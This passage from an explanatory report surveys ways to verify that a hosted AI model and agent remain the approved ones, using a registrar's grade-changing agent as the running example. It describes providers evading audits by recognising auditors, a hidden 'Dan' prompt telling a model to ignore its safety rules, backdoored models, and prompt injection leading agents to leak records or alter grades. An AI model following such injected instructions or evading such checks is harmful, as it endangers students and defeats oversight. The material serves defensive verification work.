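| Mistral-7B | Same model with a hidden "Dan" prompt | 0.895 | 0.802 |

The rank-based test is better at detecting 4-bit copies, though only slightly so for Llama, and it is useless against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The last row is the most encouraging for the registrar, because both tests usually detected when the provider had secretly added "Dan", a system prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety rules. So a test on outputs can detect some changes to the composition that do not alter the weights.

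On live services, the rank-based test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% when the auditor ran the same model on a different GPU. Those services clearly differed from the reference, but the cause may have been disclosed compression or different serving software. The MMD test flagged Mistral at Hugging Face every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

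The paper lists two limits. The auditor needs the model's weights, which rules out most of the leading commercial models, and the method wasn't tested against a provider that knows about it. Such a provider could send the real model any question likely to produce an unusual score.

### Whether newer tests change the conclusion

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, report detecting substitution of 10% of answers with a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents in fees and took a few minutes of GPU time. Older tests treat any difference from the reference as suspicious, even though honest providers run the same model in many legitimate ways. Mei, Tian and colleagues also address this weakness, and their test met its target for false alarms on all 26 plain honest endpoints. If the result holds up elsewhere, occasional substitution is much riskier for a provider than it appeared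 from Cai and colleagues' figures.

Other work doesn't require the weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes its reference answers from a trusted endpoint, so an auditor could check a reseller of a closed model against the developer's own service. The test compares the two services' answers to each prompt in a set and combines the results into one verdict. It also estimates which model the reseller substitutes and how often. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proves a limit on such estimates. If two cheap models leave the same statistical signature, an auditor can estimate their combined share of the answers, but not each model's share.

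Cai and colleagues' conclusion still holds, because a determined provider can defeat statistical tests by manipulating the sample. If the provider recognises the auditor and serves the real model for those requests, the auditor gets only genuine answers, and analysing them cannot reveal what other customers get. An unfamiliar account or a well-known set of test prompts could be enough to identify the auditor.

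The registrar's gateway could test answers to the agent's own requests, which it already handles, so the provider would have no separate audit traffic to recognise. But the university would need a reference model to run the same requests on, and if another company hosted that model, student data would go there too. A provider that altered one answer in 10,000 would probably still escape detection, since a few hundred requests would be unlikely to include an altered answer.

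### Reasoning summaries as the audit surface

A statistical test becomes much stronger if the provider helps plant a signal for it to detect. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts this signal in the reasoning summary. Some services show this short account of the model's reasoning next to the answer while hiding the full reasoning. At audit time, the paper's system, SumMark, uses only the summary, the claimed model name and a secret key.

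The preparation takes place before deployment. For each model, the auditor secretly picks about 30% of the vocabulary and trains an adapter that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The sets for any two models may overlap by at most 30%. The provider switches the adapter on when it writes a summary, and the auditor later counts the favoured words:

```
Z = (favoured words in the summary − number expected) ÷ standard deviation
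```

The expected number and the standard deviation come from earlier summaries by the claimed model, so a low Z suggests that another model wrote the current summary. At a 1% false-alarm rate, SumMark caught on average 99.9% of substitutions in mathematics, 97.5% in general questions and 100% in programming. The best ordinary text classifier caught 87%, 52% and 75%. The main tests used four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The adapters barely changed answer quality.

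The signal survives deleted words and shuffled sentences, but translating the summary into another language and back lowered detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. Forgery is a more serious problem, because the auditor accepted up to 63% of forgeries when the provider trained a substitute on genuine summaries. Some compressed copies are again hard to detect. The test flagged most of them, but it caught only 3.6% of programming summaries from an 8-bit copy of the smallest model.

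Zhang and colleagues also point out that a genuine summary doesn't prove the promised model wrote the answer. A provider could use that model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer, and summaries are short enough to make this affordable. For the registrar, the important output is the tool call that changes a grade, and SumMark puts no signal there.

### Replay and the divergence bound

A more direct check is to replay a request. The university records a request, its settings and the model's answer, then runs the same request on the declared model and compares the two answers. Zhou derives a bound on what such checks can miss.

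Let p be the share of requests on which the text from the model in use diverges from what the declared model would have produced. If an auditor replays n randomly chosen requests, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the largest p for which this probability is still at least α:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ α    →    p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

α = 0.05, n = 100:      p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/100)  = 0.0295    about 3%
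α = 0.05, n = 1,000:    p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.0030    about 0.3%
```

After 100 passes in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of requests diverge. Zhou's table uses 99% confidence, which gives a limit of 4.5% for 100 checks.

The bound depends on choosing the checks at random from the traffic that matters. Zhou suggests periodic audits with 50 prompts for each of the agent's skills, but if the provider learns the prompts, it can pass every audit and still handle other requests however it likes. Choosing from recorded requests after the answers have arrived is safer, because the provider can't improve an answer once it knows which one the auditor picked.

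Even random checks are poor at finding rare deviations. Suppose the provider, or an intruder in its systems, alters one answer in 10,000:

| Replayed requests | Chance that every check passes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

At two requests a second, one in 10,000 comes to about 17 altered answers a day. Zhou describes the bound as a safety certificate because a substituted model has to behave like the original on nearly every request. This argument is convincing if the provider's motive is to save money, since replacing 0.3% of its answers saves almost nothing. But someone who wants to change a particular student's grade needs only one altered answer, and the bound gives every altered answer the same weight, however serious the change.

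Another problem is how Zhou defines divergence, which is mainly by the share of character positions at which the two texts agree. A request counts as divergent if this share falls below a threshold. Changing a B to an A in a 400-character answer leaves 99.75% of the positions the same, which is above even the strict 98% threshold that Zhou sets for program code. Adding one word near the beginning shifts everything after it and can sharply lower the score without changing the meaning.

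For ordinary prose, Zhou lowers the threshold to 10% to allow for paraphrase. The average match between models from different providers is 11.4%, which is above this threshold, although Zhou describes it as well below. An ordinary language model used as a substitute could therefore pass many prose checks. At the best single threshold Zhou found, 14.6%, the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed substitutions add up to about 43%. Zhou responds by flagging a request if any of four similarity measures is too low, which catches more substitutions but also causes more false alarms.

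### How repeatable hosted models are

Replay is not simple, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same input. Setting the temperature to zero makes it choose the most likely token each time. But a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order when it is also serving other customers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services at temperature zero and never got exactly the answer their own copy produced.

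Zhou measured repeatability for nine models at temperature zero, using 100 prompts and up to 10 repetitions. The figures are the average share of matching character positions between two answers from the same model.

| Model | Match with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
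| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The most repeatable model scores 5.8 times as high as the least repeatable one. Zhou recommends using repeatable models in the middle of a chain of agents, where an unverifiable answer would affect all the later steps. But Zhou accessed the models through OpenRouter, so part of the spread in scores may come from differences between hosts rather than the models. The paper also reports 5,400 calls, but testing nine models on 100 prompts with 10 repetitions each would take 9,000.

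Repeatability can be improved. Zhou cites EigenAI, a system that produced identical output every time on a fixed type of GPU, with a negligible loss of speed. *DiFR* (2025) instead allows for small numerical differences in the comparison. Its basic version needs the random seed that the provider used and reliably detects misconfigurations from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The result applies to the whole batch, so if the registrar's requests produce 200 tokens each, a failed check would not show which of the 25 to 50 requests were wrong. A more sensitive version compares activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model, and can detect small compression errors from a single token.

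Replay works best for models with open weights. In another experiment, Zhou hid backdoors in three open models and replayed requests against the originals. Replay detected at least 90% of the altered models in every configuration, because the training that added a backdoor also changed the answers to harmless prompts. With a closed model, the auditor can usually replay a request only at the provider that originally answered it. If that provider has used the same cheap substitute since September, the substitute will also answer the replay, so the two texts will match.

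### Cryptographic proof of inference

A provider can prove which weights it used without disclosing them. It publishes a commitment to the weights, then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, showing that the committed weights produce this output from this input. The registrar's office could record the commitment in September and check in November that answers still come from the same weights. The proof wouldn't show whether those weights were any good, and it would cover the provider's filters and hidden prompts only if the provider included them in the computation.

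*NanoZK* (2026) notes that only contracts currently deter providers from substituting models or forging results. Proving that a result came from the stated model takes a lot of computation, because the prover has to turn the model's whole run into equations, about 10 billion of them for a language model by Zhou's estimate. Some steps, such as converting scores into probabilities, are hard to express as equations. *NanoZK* splits the work into a separate proof for each layer of the model.

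*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, one of the better-known systems, takes 388.3 seconds to prove an answer from Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to check the proof, which is only 183 kilobytes. Llama-2-7B is small by today's standards, so proving an answer from the models that most agents call should take longer.

Proofs that take less compute generally cover less of the model's computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and takes 12.44 milliseconds to verify, but it opens only the values along one path of neurons. Its proof is about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the model's weights, which a closed model's provider may not want to reveal. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) hides the weights and covers a sample of the model's matrix multiplications. If a model uses only some of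 its parts for each token, the prover can skip the rest.

Zhou's proof takes 174 milliseconds for a 1,000-character answer because it shows only that the answer and its replay are similar enough. Whoever runs the replay still has to be honest about which model they used.

### Proving a random sample of answers

Proving very few answers also saves money. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that any provider substituting models does so to cut costs and therefore has to do it often.

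1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model.
2. With every answer, it returns a commitment to the scores from which it chose each token.
3. An auditor posing as an ordinary customer sends a request, receives the answer, and only then asks for a proof.
4. The provider recomputes the answer at full precision, following the same choice of tokens, and proves how far the committed scores are from the recomputed ones.

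The provider has to commit to its scores before it knows who is asking, so it can't switch to the real model after learning about the audit. Comparing scores also tolerates the rounding errors that make exact replay fail, because these errors produce small differences while a different model produces large ones. For Llama-3-70B, the distance between the two sets of scores exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest use, compared with 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for a model with 8 billion parameters.

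For a single answer, the check detected the smaller models at least 42% of the time and 8-bit copies at least 1.3% of the time. The estimated false-alarm rate was below one in 100,000, though Guo and colleagues had to extrapolate this from a few thousand answers. If a provider cheats on 10% of its requests and the check catches 1% of the cheated answers, an auditor needs about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of catching it at least once:

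```
n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000
```

Keeping the records reduces an honest provider's throughput by at most 1%. An audited answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as normal, so a 10-second answer would take between one and two and a half hours to check. This would be a small amount of work for a service that handles billions of requests.

Guo and colleagues present the method as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype does the checking inside Intel TDX, the processor-based protection that TEE.fail broke. They write that a zero-knowledge proof could replace TDX with substantially higher overhead, which they didn't measure. The low overhead they report therefore applies only to an audit that still relies on a chip maker.

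*IMMACULATE* also excludes the registrar's worst case. It considers only providers that cheat on at least 10% of requests and gain financially. If one answer in 10,000 is altered, the same formula gives about three million audits. The method is promising for keeping a provider from quietly selling a cheaper model, but not for protecting one student's grade from an intruder at the provider.

### Signed receipts

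Receipts require the fewest resources of the four checks. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), an individual's draft internet standard, describes one format. For each request, an issuer signs a short record containing the model's name, a hash of the request, the rules applied, the time, and whether the request was allowed or blocked.

If the provider of the registrar's model issued such receipts, it couldn't later change the record or deny having signed it, which is an improvement on a log that the provider can edit. But the provider writes the model's name into the receipt, and Chueayen states that the format doesn't establish that the named model ran. The provider also chooses the timestamp and can choose not to issue a receipt for an embarrassing request. The university would therefore have to trust the provider as much as before, though it would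 have signed evidence of what the provider claimed.

The format also contains no hash of the answer, so it can't be used to show what the model replied in a dispute over a grade. Another gap is that a request to change one student's grade, like a short settings file, has so few possible wordings that an outsider could guess it from its hash. Chueayen warns that such hashes may count as personal data and suggests computing them with a secret key.

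A related draft that Chueayen describes, the Attested Inference Receipt, adds hashes of the input and output and requires evidence from a trusted execution environment. Without such evidence, receipts are most useful together with one of the other checks. If a replay or a statistical test suggests that the provider ran a different model, the university can take a signed receipt with the original model's name to the provider, or to a court, as evidence.

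## Does a correct fingerprint show that the system will behave acceptably?

A correct fingerprint shows that the registrar's agent has the same parts in November as when the office approved it in September, but not that the office was right to approve it. The September tests are evidence of how the agent will behave in November only if the tests were sound and the work in November resembles the work in the tests.

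Suppose the office tried the agent on 500 past requests and found no errors. By the formula that Zhou uses for replayed requests, even a perfect result leaves room for a fairly high error rate:

```
highest error rate consistent with the test (95% confidence) = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%
at two requests a second = up to about 1,000 errors a day
```

Measuring the agent can't improve this figure. It only shows that the figure still refers to the agent that is running.

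The figure also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 5% of grade appeals wrong but only 0.1% of everything else, and appeals pile up after the autumn exams:

```
September tests, 1% appeals:    0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.15% errors
November work, 20% appeals:     0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1% errors
```

The agent now makes about seven times as many errors per request, with every digest unchanged.

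### From hashes to properties

Computer scientists worked on this gap long before AI agents existed. In 2004 Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed semantic remote attestation, in which a trusted virtual machine attests to what a program does instead of reporting a hash of its code. For example, a virtual machine running a program can block it from opening network connections and attest to that restriction, whichever version of the program is running. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traces later work with similar aims, including a 2009 argument by Kil and colleagues that attestation has to cover the changing state of a running program as well as its state at boot.

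Property-based attestation still uses hashes, but a trusted authority interprets them for the verifier. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that receives an ordinary signed measurement and asks the authority which measurements have the required property. The registrar's gateway could require "serving software that keeps no copy of student data" and accept any version on the authority's list. The office then doesn't have to judge each patch, but the authority still has to find out whether a version has the property.

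### Certificates for test results

One way to establish a property is to test for it inside protected hardware. Developers already publish test scores in model cards, but these are self-declarations. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, produce hardware-signed evidence for such scores:

1. An Intel SGX enclave loads a short Python program called the measurer. The enclave's own measurement covers this program and the libraries it uses.
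2. The measurer reads the model and the test set into protected memory and hashes them as it reads, so nobody can exchange a file between the hashing and the test.
3. It runs the model on every test item and counts the correct answers.
4. The processor signs the enclave's measurement together with a hash of the result.

The resulting certificate links hashes of the model and the test set to the accuracy. The verifier also checks which claims the enclave is authorized to certify. For instance, an enclave that counts the women in a dataset can't certify a model's accuracy.

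Duddu and colleagues measured how much running time certification added for six small classifiers, the largest of which had 14.7 million parameters. Certifying accuracy added at most 0.35%, and the longest test, which ran for almost two hours, took an extra 0.14 seconds. Certifying a single answer added between 39% and 3,955%, because one hardware signature takes 23 to 32 milliseconds and the smallest model finishes in under one millisecond.

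A faster method is to create a signing key inside the enclave, attest that key once and sign each answer with it. The paper's table lists its overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table give 17% to 117%, so the listed figures seem to be ratios mislabeled as percentages. The baseline for all these figures is the same work already running inside an enclave, so they exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself.

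Large language models need a GPU, which an SGX enclave doesn't cover. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore run the test in an Intel TDX virtual machine connected to an Nvidia H100. Their certificate for an evaluation contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the score, along with the GPU's attestation. The verifier doesn't need to see the model or the questions.

Test and training sets can be too big for protected memory, and an attacker who controls the disk could change a record after the software has hashed the file. The system therefore hashes each record when it reads it. Training software often reads records in random order, which would give a different result each time if the hashes were chained as in a TPM register. Multiplying them avoids this:

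```
h(d₁ ∥ 1) × h(d₂ ∥ 2) × … × h(dₙ ∥ n)        (modulo a 2,048-bit prime)
```

The order of the factors does not affect the product, but each record dᵢ is joined to its position number, so the product changes if an attacker swaps two records.

The table gives the times for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Both columns were measured inside the protected virtual machine.

| Task | Without certificate | With certificate |
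|---|---|---|
| MMLU test, questions in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min |
| MMLU test, questions read from disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min |
| One answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| Session of 50 questions | 227 s | 256 s |

The paper's abstract gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but its tables show up to 11.4%. Those percentages are also shares of the total time, which includes the overhead itself. Compared with the time without a certificate, the session took about 13% longer. For a single answer, most of the extra time was spent hashing the model, so a server that kept the digest in protected memory, as Omega does, could presumably avoid most of it.

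Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with an automated prover, but they exclude physical attacks on the memory connection, such as TEE.fail. They also mention *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025), which likewise uses protected hardware to attest the code, the model and its outputs. They say none of the earlier systems they discuss deals with the particular difficulties of large generative models, such as datasets too large for protected memory.

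### From a test score to a safe agent

Even if the registrar's supplier presents a genuine certificate of this kind, with a high score on a well-known benchmark, the office will still lack several pieces of information it needs.

| What the certificate shows | What the office needs to know |
|---|---|
| Which weights and tokenizer took the test | How those weights act with the office's prompt and tools |
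| The score on one set of questions | How often the agent changes a grade wrongly |
| Which program computed the score | Whether that program measures anything relevant |
| The result of one run | How many other runs the supplier kept to itself |

Chantasantitam and colleagues' definition of an evaluation does not include a system prompt or tools. The certificate for the model therefore remains correct if an employee edits the prompt, even though the edit may change how the system behaves.

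The last gap is that a supplier can mislead the office with genuine certificates by publishing only the tests its model passes. If an unsuitable model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a supplier that tries 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). The office can prevent this by choosing the questions itself after the supplier has committed to the model's hash.

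Duddu and colleagues state that attestation guarantees which computation took place, but not that the computation was correct. Their example is differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. A certificate can show that the developer used the method, but the code may still contain a bug that weakens the protection. They leave the quality of the test set to outside certifiers. An honestly run test can also miss a backdoor, because a model that misbehaves only when it reads a certain phrase will score normally if no test question contains that phrase.

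The office could close the first gap by writing a measurer that loads the whole agent, with its prompt, tools and settings, and runs it on several hundred past appeals, some with planted instructions. According to Duddu and colleagues, their system can attest any property expressible in Python. The certificate would then link the test result to the same fingerprint that the gateway checks. Neither paper tests a complete agent, so nobody knows yet how well this would work. The test would also cover only the kinds of appeal that somebody thought to include.

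### Parts approved one at a time

Most agents gain tools after their first approval, and each new tool can be harmless in itself. Suppose the registrar's agent can already read student records, and the office approves a second tool that sends email so the agent can remind lecturers of deadlines. The agent can now email student records to anyone, although nobody at the office approved that.

The office properly approved the mail tool and added its hash to the reference values, so the new composition's fingerprint matches and doesn't reveal the problem. Kurtz and Krawiecka raise the same concern in their governance taxonomy. They write that a series of individually authorised steps can lead to an outcome that nobody considered when authorising any of them, and that existing access systems weren't designed to evaluate combinations of tools and permissions while an agent is working.

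The danger is greater for an agent than for an ordinary program because an agent chooses how to combine its tools. A script with both permissions would leak records only if somebody wrote it to do so, but a sentence in a student's letter may be enough to prompt an agent to leak them.

*Agentic Shadow Infrastructure* (Campbell, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes checking for this in two stages. B is the approved composition, E is the running composition, and P is the organisation's policy on which capabilities the agent may have.

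```
Stage 1:  D = everything that is in E or in B, but not in both
          the composition has changed without approval if D isn't empty

Stage 2:  reach(B) = everything the approved parts can do together
          the approvals have added up to something new if reach(B) goes beyond P
```

Stage 1 is essentially the fingerprint comparison, and it finds nothing wrong with the mail tool. Stage 2 works because the reach of two parts together can be larger than the sum of their separate reaches:

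```
reach({reader})        = {see student records}
reach({mail})          = {send text to any address}
reach({reader, mail})  = {see student records, send text to any address,
                          send student records to any address}
```

If P forbids student records from leaving the university, the third capability violates it and the agent's approval needs to be reviewed. Campbell also takes safeguards into account. If the gateway lets the mail tool send only to university addresses, the violation is possible in principle but blocked in practice, and stage 2 doesn't flag it unless somebody removes the restriction.

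Campbell's own example is less convincing because it requires the agent to exceed its approval. The agent gets permission to create temporary stores for one dataset only, then to read a second dataset, then to delegate work to another agent. It ends up with a permanent, searchable copy of the second dataset that the other agent can query. If software enforced the limits of the first permission, that copy couldn't exist. If nothing enforced them, the agent could already have made the copy after the second approval, but Campbell dates the violation to the third. The reader and the mail tool don't have this problem, because each can stay within its own approval.

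In a second example, the same agent gets another summarising tool, a higher rate limit and a formatting tool. Three components change, as in the first example, so a check that only counted changes would treat the two cases alike. Stage 2 finds no violation, because the changes together allow nothing that the policy forbids.

People can't review every combination by hand, because even ten tools form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Campbell suggests treating the parts as a network and having a program search it for forbidden paths, which computers do quickly. But somebody must first write down what each part can do and what the policy forbids. If the office never recorded the rule about student records leaving the university, the search would find nothing wrong.

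The preprint contains no experiment, only a plan for one. Campbell also acknowledges that the basic idea is old. Organisations have long separated duties so that, for example, the person who enters a payment can't also approve it. Campbell adds the history of approvals. The registrar's office would find the mail problem just as well by checking its current list of tools, though the history would help it see which approval to reconsider.

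### Watching actions instead of parts

If a list of approved parts can't show what an agent will do, the office could monitor the agent's actions instead. It would then be looking for what harms students, such as wrong grades and leaked records, rather than for unfamiliar hashes. Monitoring can also reveal a hijack by planted instructions, which leaves every measured part unchanged. It works even when a provider hosts the model and nobody at the university can hash the weights. The office also doesn't need to approve the agent again after a security patch, as long as the agent keeps doing the same job.

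Li and colleagues build such a system, AEGIS, for the computing clusters that universities share among research projects, and call the method behavioural attestation. Each agent starts with a signed profile, tied to its job, that specifies which files, network addresses and tools it may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A monitoring program in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, connects to a network or starts a program. Every second, the machine sends a signed record of these actions to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts its access to files, suspends it or ends the job.

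The researchers staged four attacks, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them every time.

| Attack | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a shared data file | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder on a shared machine | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool | 519 bytes |
| Two agents that pass data between them | 503 bytes |

Detection took about half a second in every case, mostly because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval between checks. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. Monitoring added more overhead. In a worst-case test, opening files took 24% longer and reading them took 28% longer.

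On recordings of the same attacks, three simpler defences (inspecting network traffic, auditing file access and strict sandboxing) each detected two of the four. Analysing each agent separately detected none. AEGIS compares agents with one another to catch attacks like the fourth, in which one agent writes a file that the other reads and neither looks suspicious alone.

Four attacks are a small sample, and the checks match them closely. When Li and colleagues switched off any one of four specialised checks, exactly one attack got through, so a fifth kind of attack might well get through even with every check on. One of those checks looks for known injection phrases and is off by default. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but even if those were a random sample of normal work, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%.

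AEGIS also reacts after the first violation instead of preventing it. A loss of 68 bytes is trivial for a research cluster, but for the registrar it can include a student's name, number and grade.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the guarantee is only as good as the profile. The registrar's agent has permission to write grades. When it raises a grade because of a planted sentence, it uses the approved tool, the approved address and very little data, so a monitor of files and connections would record the same activity as for a proper correction.

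### What an action means depends on who performs it

Monitoring actions still requires identifying the agent that takes them. Oswal and Cadeddu's warning about replaced dependencies applies here too, since a perfect record of actions can describe an agent that somebody has altered. Their company builds software for controlling agents and they report no measurements, but a calculation with invented numbers supports their warning.

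Suppose the agent reads 400 student records in one night. The approved agent does this in 1% of its sessions, for end-of-term reports, while an agent with a maliciously swapped component would do it in half of its sessions. How suspicious the office should be depends on how likely a swap was beforehand:

| Chance of a swap before the reading | Chance of a swap after it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the fingerprint matches) | 0.5% |
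| 1 in 2 (the fingerprint doesn't match) | 98% |

The same action is almost certainly routine in the first case and an attack in the second. Without a measurement, the office would have to investigate every large reading or ignore them all.

A composition check can also block a swapped component before it does anything, whereas a monitor can respond only after an action breaks a rule. Some swaps never lead to such an action. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, for example, an unapproved model carried out a harmless request. If a contractor replaced the registrar's model with a cheaper one that judged appeals badly, the new model would open the same files and call the same tools, but the September test results would no longer apply.

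A system that monitors actions still needs its own components measured. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the program that collects the evidence and the job scheduler are trustworthy. An attacker who replaced the collecting program could send the verifier a false record of harmless actions. A measured boot can show that the machine loaded the approved kernel and collecting program.

Both kinds of check pass even when the approved agent misreads an honest appeal and raises the wrong grade through the approved tool, so the September test is the office's main evidence of how often this happens.

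## What should a governing system do with the measurement?

The registrar's gateway has to decide on each request based on signed evidence. Someone at the university has to write the rules for those decisions beforehand, including what the gateway does when a harmless patch has changed a hash.

### One request, from evidence to outcome

Suppose the server team patched the agent's serving software overnight, and the office hasn't tested the new version yet. At 10:00 the agent asks to change a grade. The gateway goes through these rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

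```
1. signature invalid, nonce wrong or machine unknown   → refuse, alert the security team
2. a measurement missing or too old                    → measure again; refuse if that fails
3. a component on the revoked list                     → refuse, send for review
4. all components match an approved combination        → allow
5. only the serving software differs, and its
   publisher signed the new version                    → allow reading only, send for review
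6. anything else                                       → refuse, send for review
```

The signature verifies with the key that staff recorded for this server, and the nonce is the one the gateway sent a second ago. These checks come first because comparing the hashes in forged evidence would be pointless. Seven of the eight component hashes match the September values. The eighth, for the serving software, is new but matches a release the publisher signed, so rule 5 applies. The agent may read records, but the grade change goes to an employee, who can make it by hand.

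If the write tool had changed instead, rule 6 would apply and the agent couldn't even read, because a tool's code runs next to the agent and could send out whatever the agent reads. Restricting an agent to reading makes sense only if the office has some reason to trust the changed part with student data.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six outcomes besides allowing and denying: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Rule 5 narrows the agent's permissions and escalates the request. Rolling back would help if a review found that a bad version had already changed grades, provided the database had kept the old ones. Tallam also wants decisions to depend on what happened earlier in the session. For example, an agent that has read confidential records could lose the right to send anything outside. In Tallam's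 tests, the core of the policy program made each decision in a few microseconds, but nobody has yet tested the full design on a benchmark with live agents.

Oswal and Cadeddu point out that if a system refuses by default, an outage of the checking service stops every agent that depends on it. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and those hours could fall on the day exam results are due. Oswal and Cadeddu still prefer refusing by default to letting agents through unchecked, and for grade changes they are probably right.

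They also describe a verifier in their own system that verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It reported this whenever there were no errors, and a disconnected verifier produces none. The registrar's office could detect such a failure by regularly sending evidence with a deliberately wrong hash and checking that the gateway refuses it.

### Releasing keys only against a match

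The gateway can refuse only the requests that reach it. If the agent's program holds the permanent password for the records database, a swapped tool could use it to bypass the gateway. It's safer to keep the password away from the agent and issue a temporary credential after each successful match.

The credential should expire because the match describes the agent only at the time of measurement. Credentials in Oswal and Cadeddu's system last for minutes, and the operator withdraws an agent's access by not issuing the next one. An agent can do a lot in a few minutes, so the system also checks a kill switch on every request. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* also specifies short-lived credentials, each limited to particular capabilities and resources. The registrar's gateway could issue a five-minute credential for reading and a single-use one for each grade change.

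The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) applies the same idea to the model. OPAQUE, the company behind the TRACE format, released it in September 2026 for developers whose customers want to run a confidential model on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026) describes it as a developer preview in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Suppose the registrar's supplier delivers a new model this way. The steps below follow *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer.

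1. The supplier and a custodian, who runs the service that releases the key, both sign a manifest. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence required.
2. The weights arrive encrypted. The serving program starts in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the university's server and asks the key service for the key.
3. The key service sends a challenge that works only once.
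4. The TEE returns signed evidence tied to the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary public key. If the policy requires a GPU, the GPU supplies evidence too.
5. The key service compares the evidence with the manifest. If everything matches, it encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so that only this program can read it. Otherwise it sends no key.
6. The program has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

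A TPM can also withhold a key until the measurements match, but it enforces conditions fixed when somebody sealed the key. With WCM, a remote service makes the decision, so the supplier can withdraw permission after learning of a security hole.

Siddique ran a small example with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The key service released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The public test suite's 91 cases also use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Pogorelec reports OPAQUE's claim that it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The TEE.fail researchers extracted signing keys from chips, and the key service can't detect evidence signed with an extracted key.

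Even on sound hardware, WCM depends on the approved program behaving well. Siddique warns that the check does not remove a program's function for exporting the weights. A Python program can also mark the key as deleted while copies remain in memory.

WCM protects the supplier's weights but does little to protect student records. Its manifest doesn't cover the agent's prompt and tools, so an employee who edits the prompt will still get answers from the model. To protect the records, the university would have to make its database credentials depend on a match in the same way, and include the prompt and tools in the measurement.

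### Which changes need a new approval

In June 2026 OPAQUE (2026) released Agent Manifest, a format for recording an approved agent. According to the *Agent Manifest SDK*, alpha software for creating these records, a manifest can cover ten items: the agent's system prompt, governance rules, tool descriptions, model, reference documents, memory, decision log, delegation chain, software supply chain and record of human approvals.

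A governing system can't make approval depend on all ten items, because the decision log and the conversation change with every request. For a hosted model, the manifest contains only a name and version.

In the software's example, the manifest expires after 90 days. A deadline is useful even if no component changes, because the mix of requests may have changed since the tests. Approved memory has its own time limit.

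The registrar's office could respond to changes as follows. The frequencies are rough.

| Component | Typical frequency of change | Response to a new value |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and adapters | Every few months | Refuse until the agent passes the September tests again |
| Serving software | Weekly or monthly | Reading only, until a short test passes |
| System prompt | Any day | Refuse until a second person has read the changed lines |
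| Tool code and descriptions | Each release | Refuse until someone has tested the tool together with the others |
| Permissions | When duties change | Accept reductions at once; review any extension |
| Settings | Any time | Accept values within the tested range; refuse others |
| Reference documents, such as grading rules | Each term | Refuse until the registrar has signed the new text |
| Standing notes in memory | Any day | Ignore the note until a person approves it, for 30 days at most |

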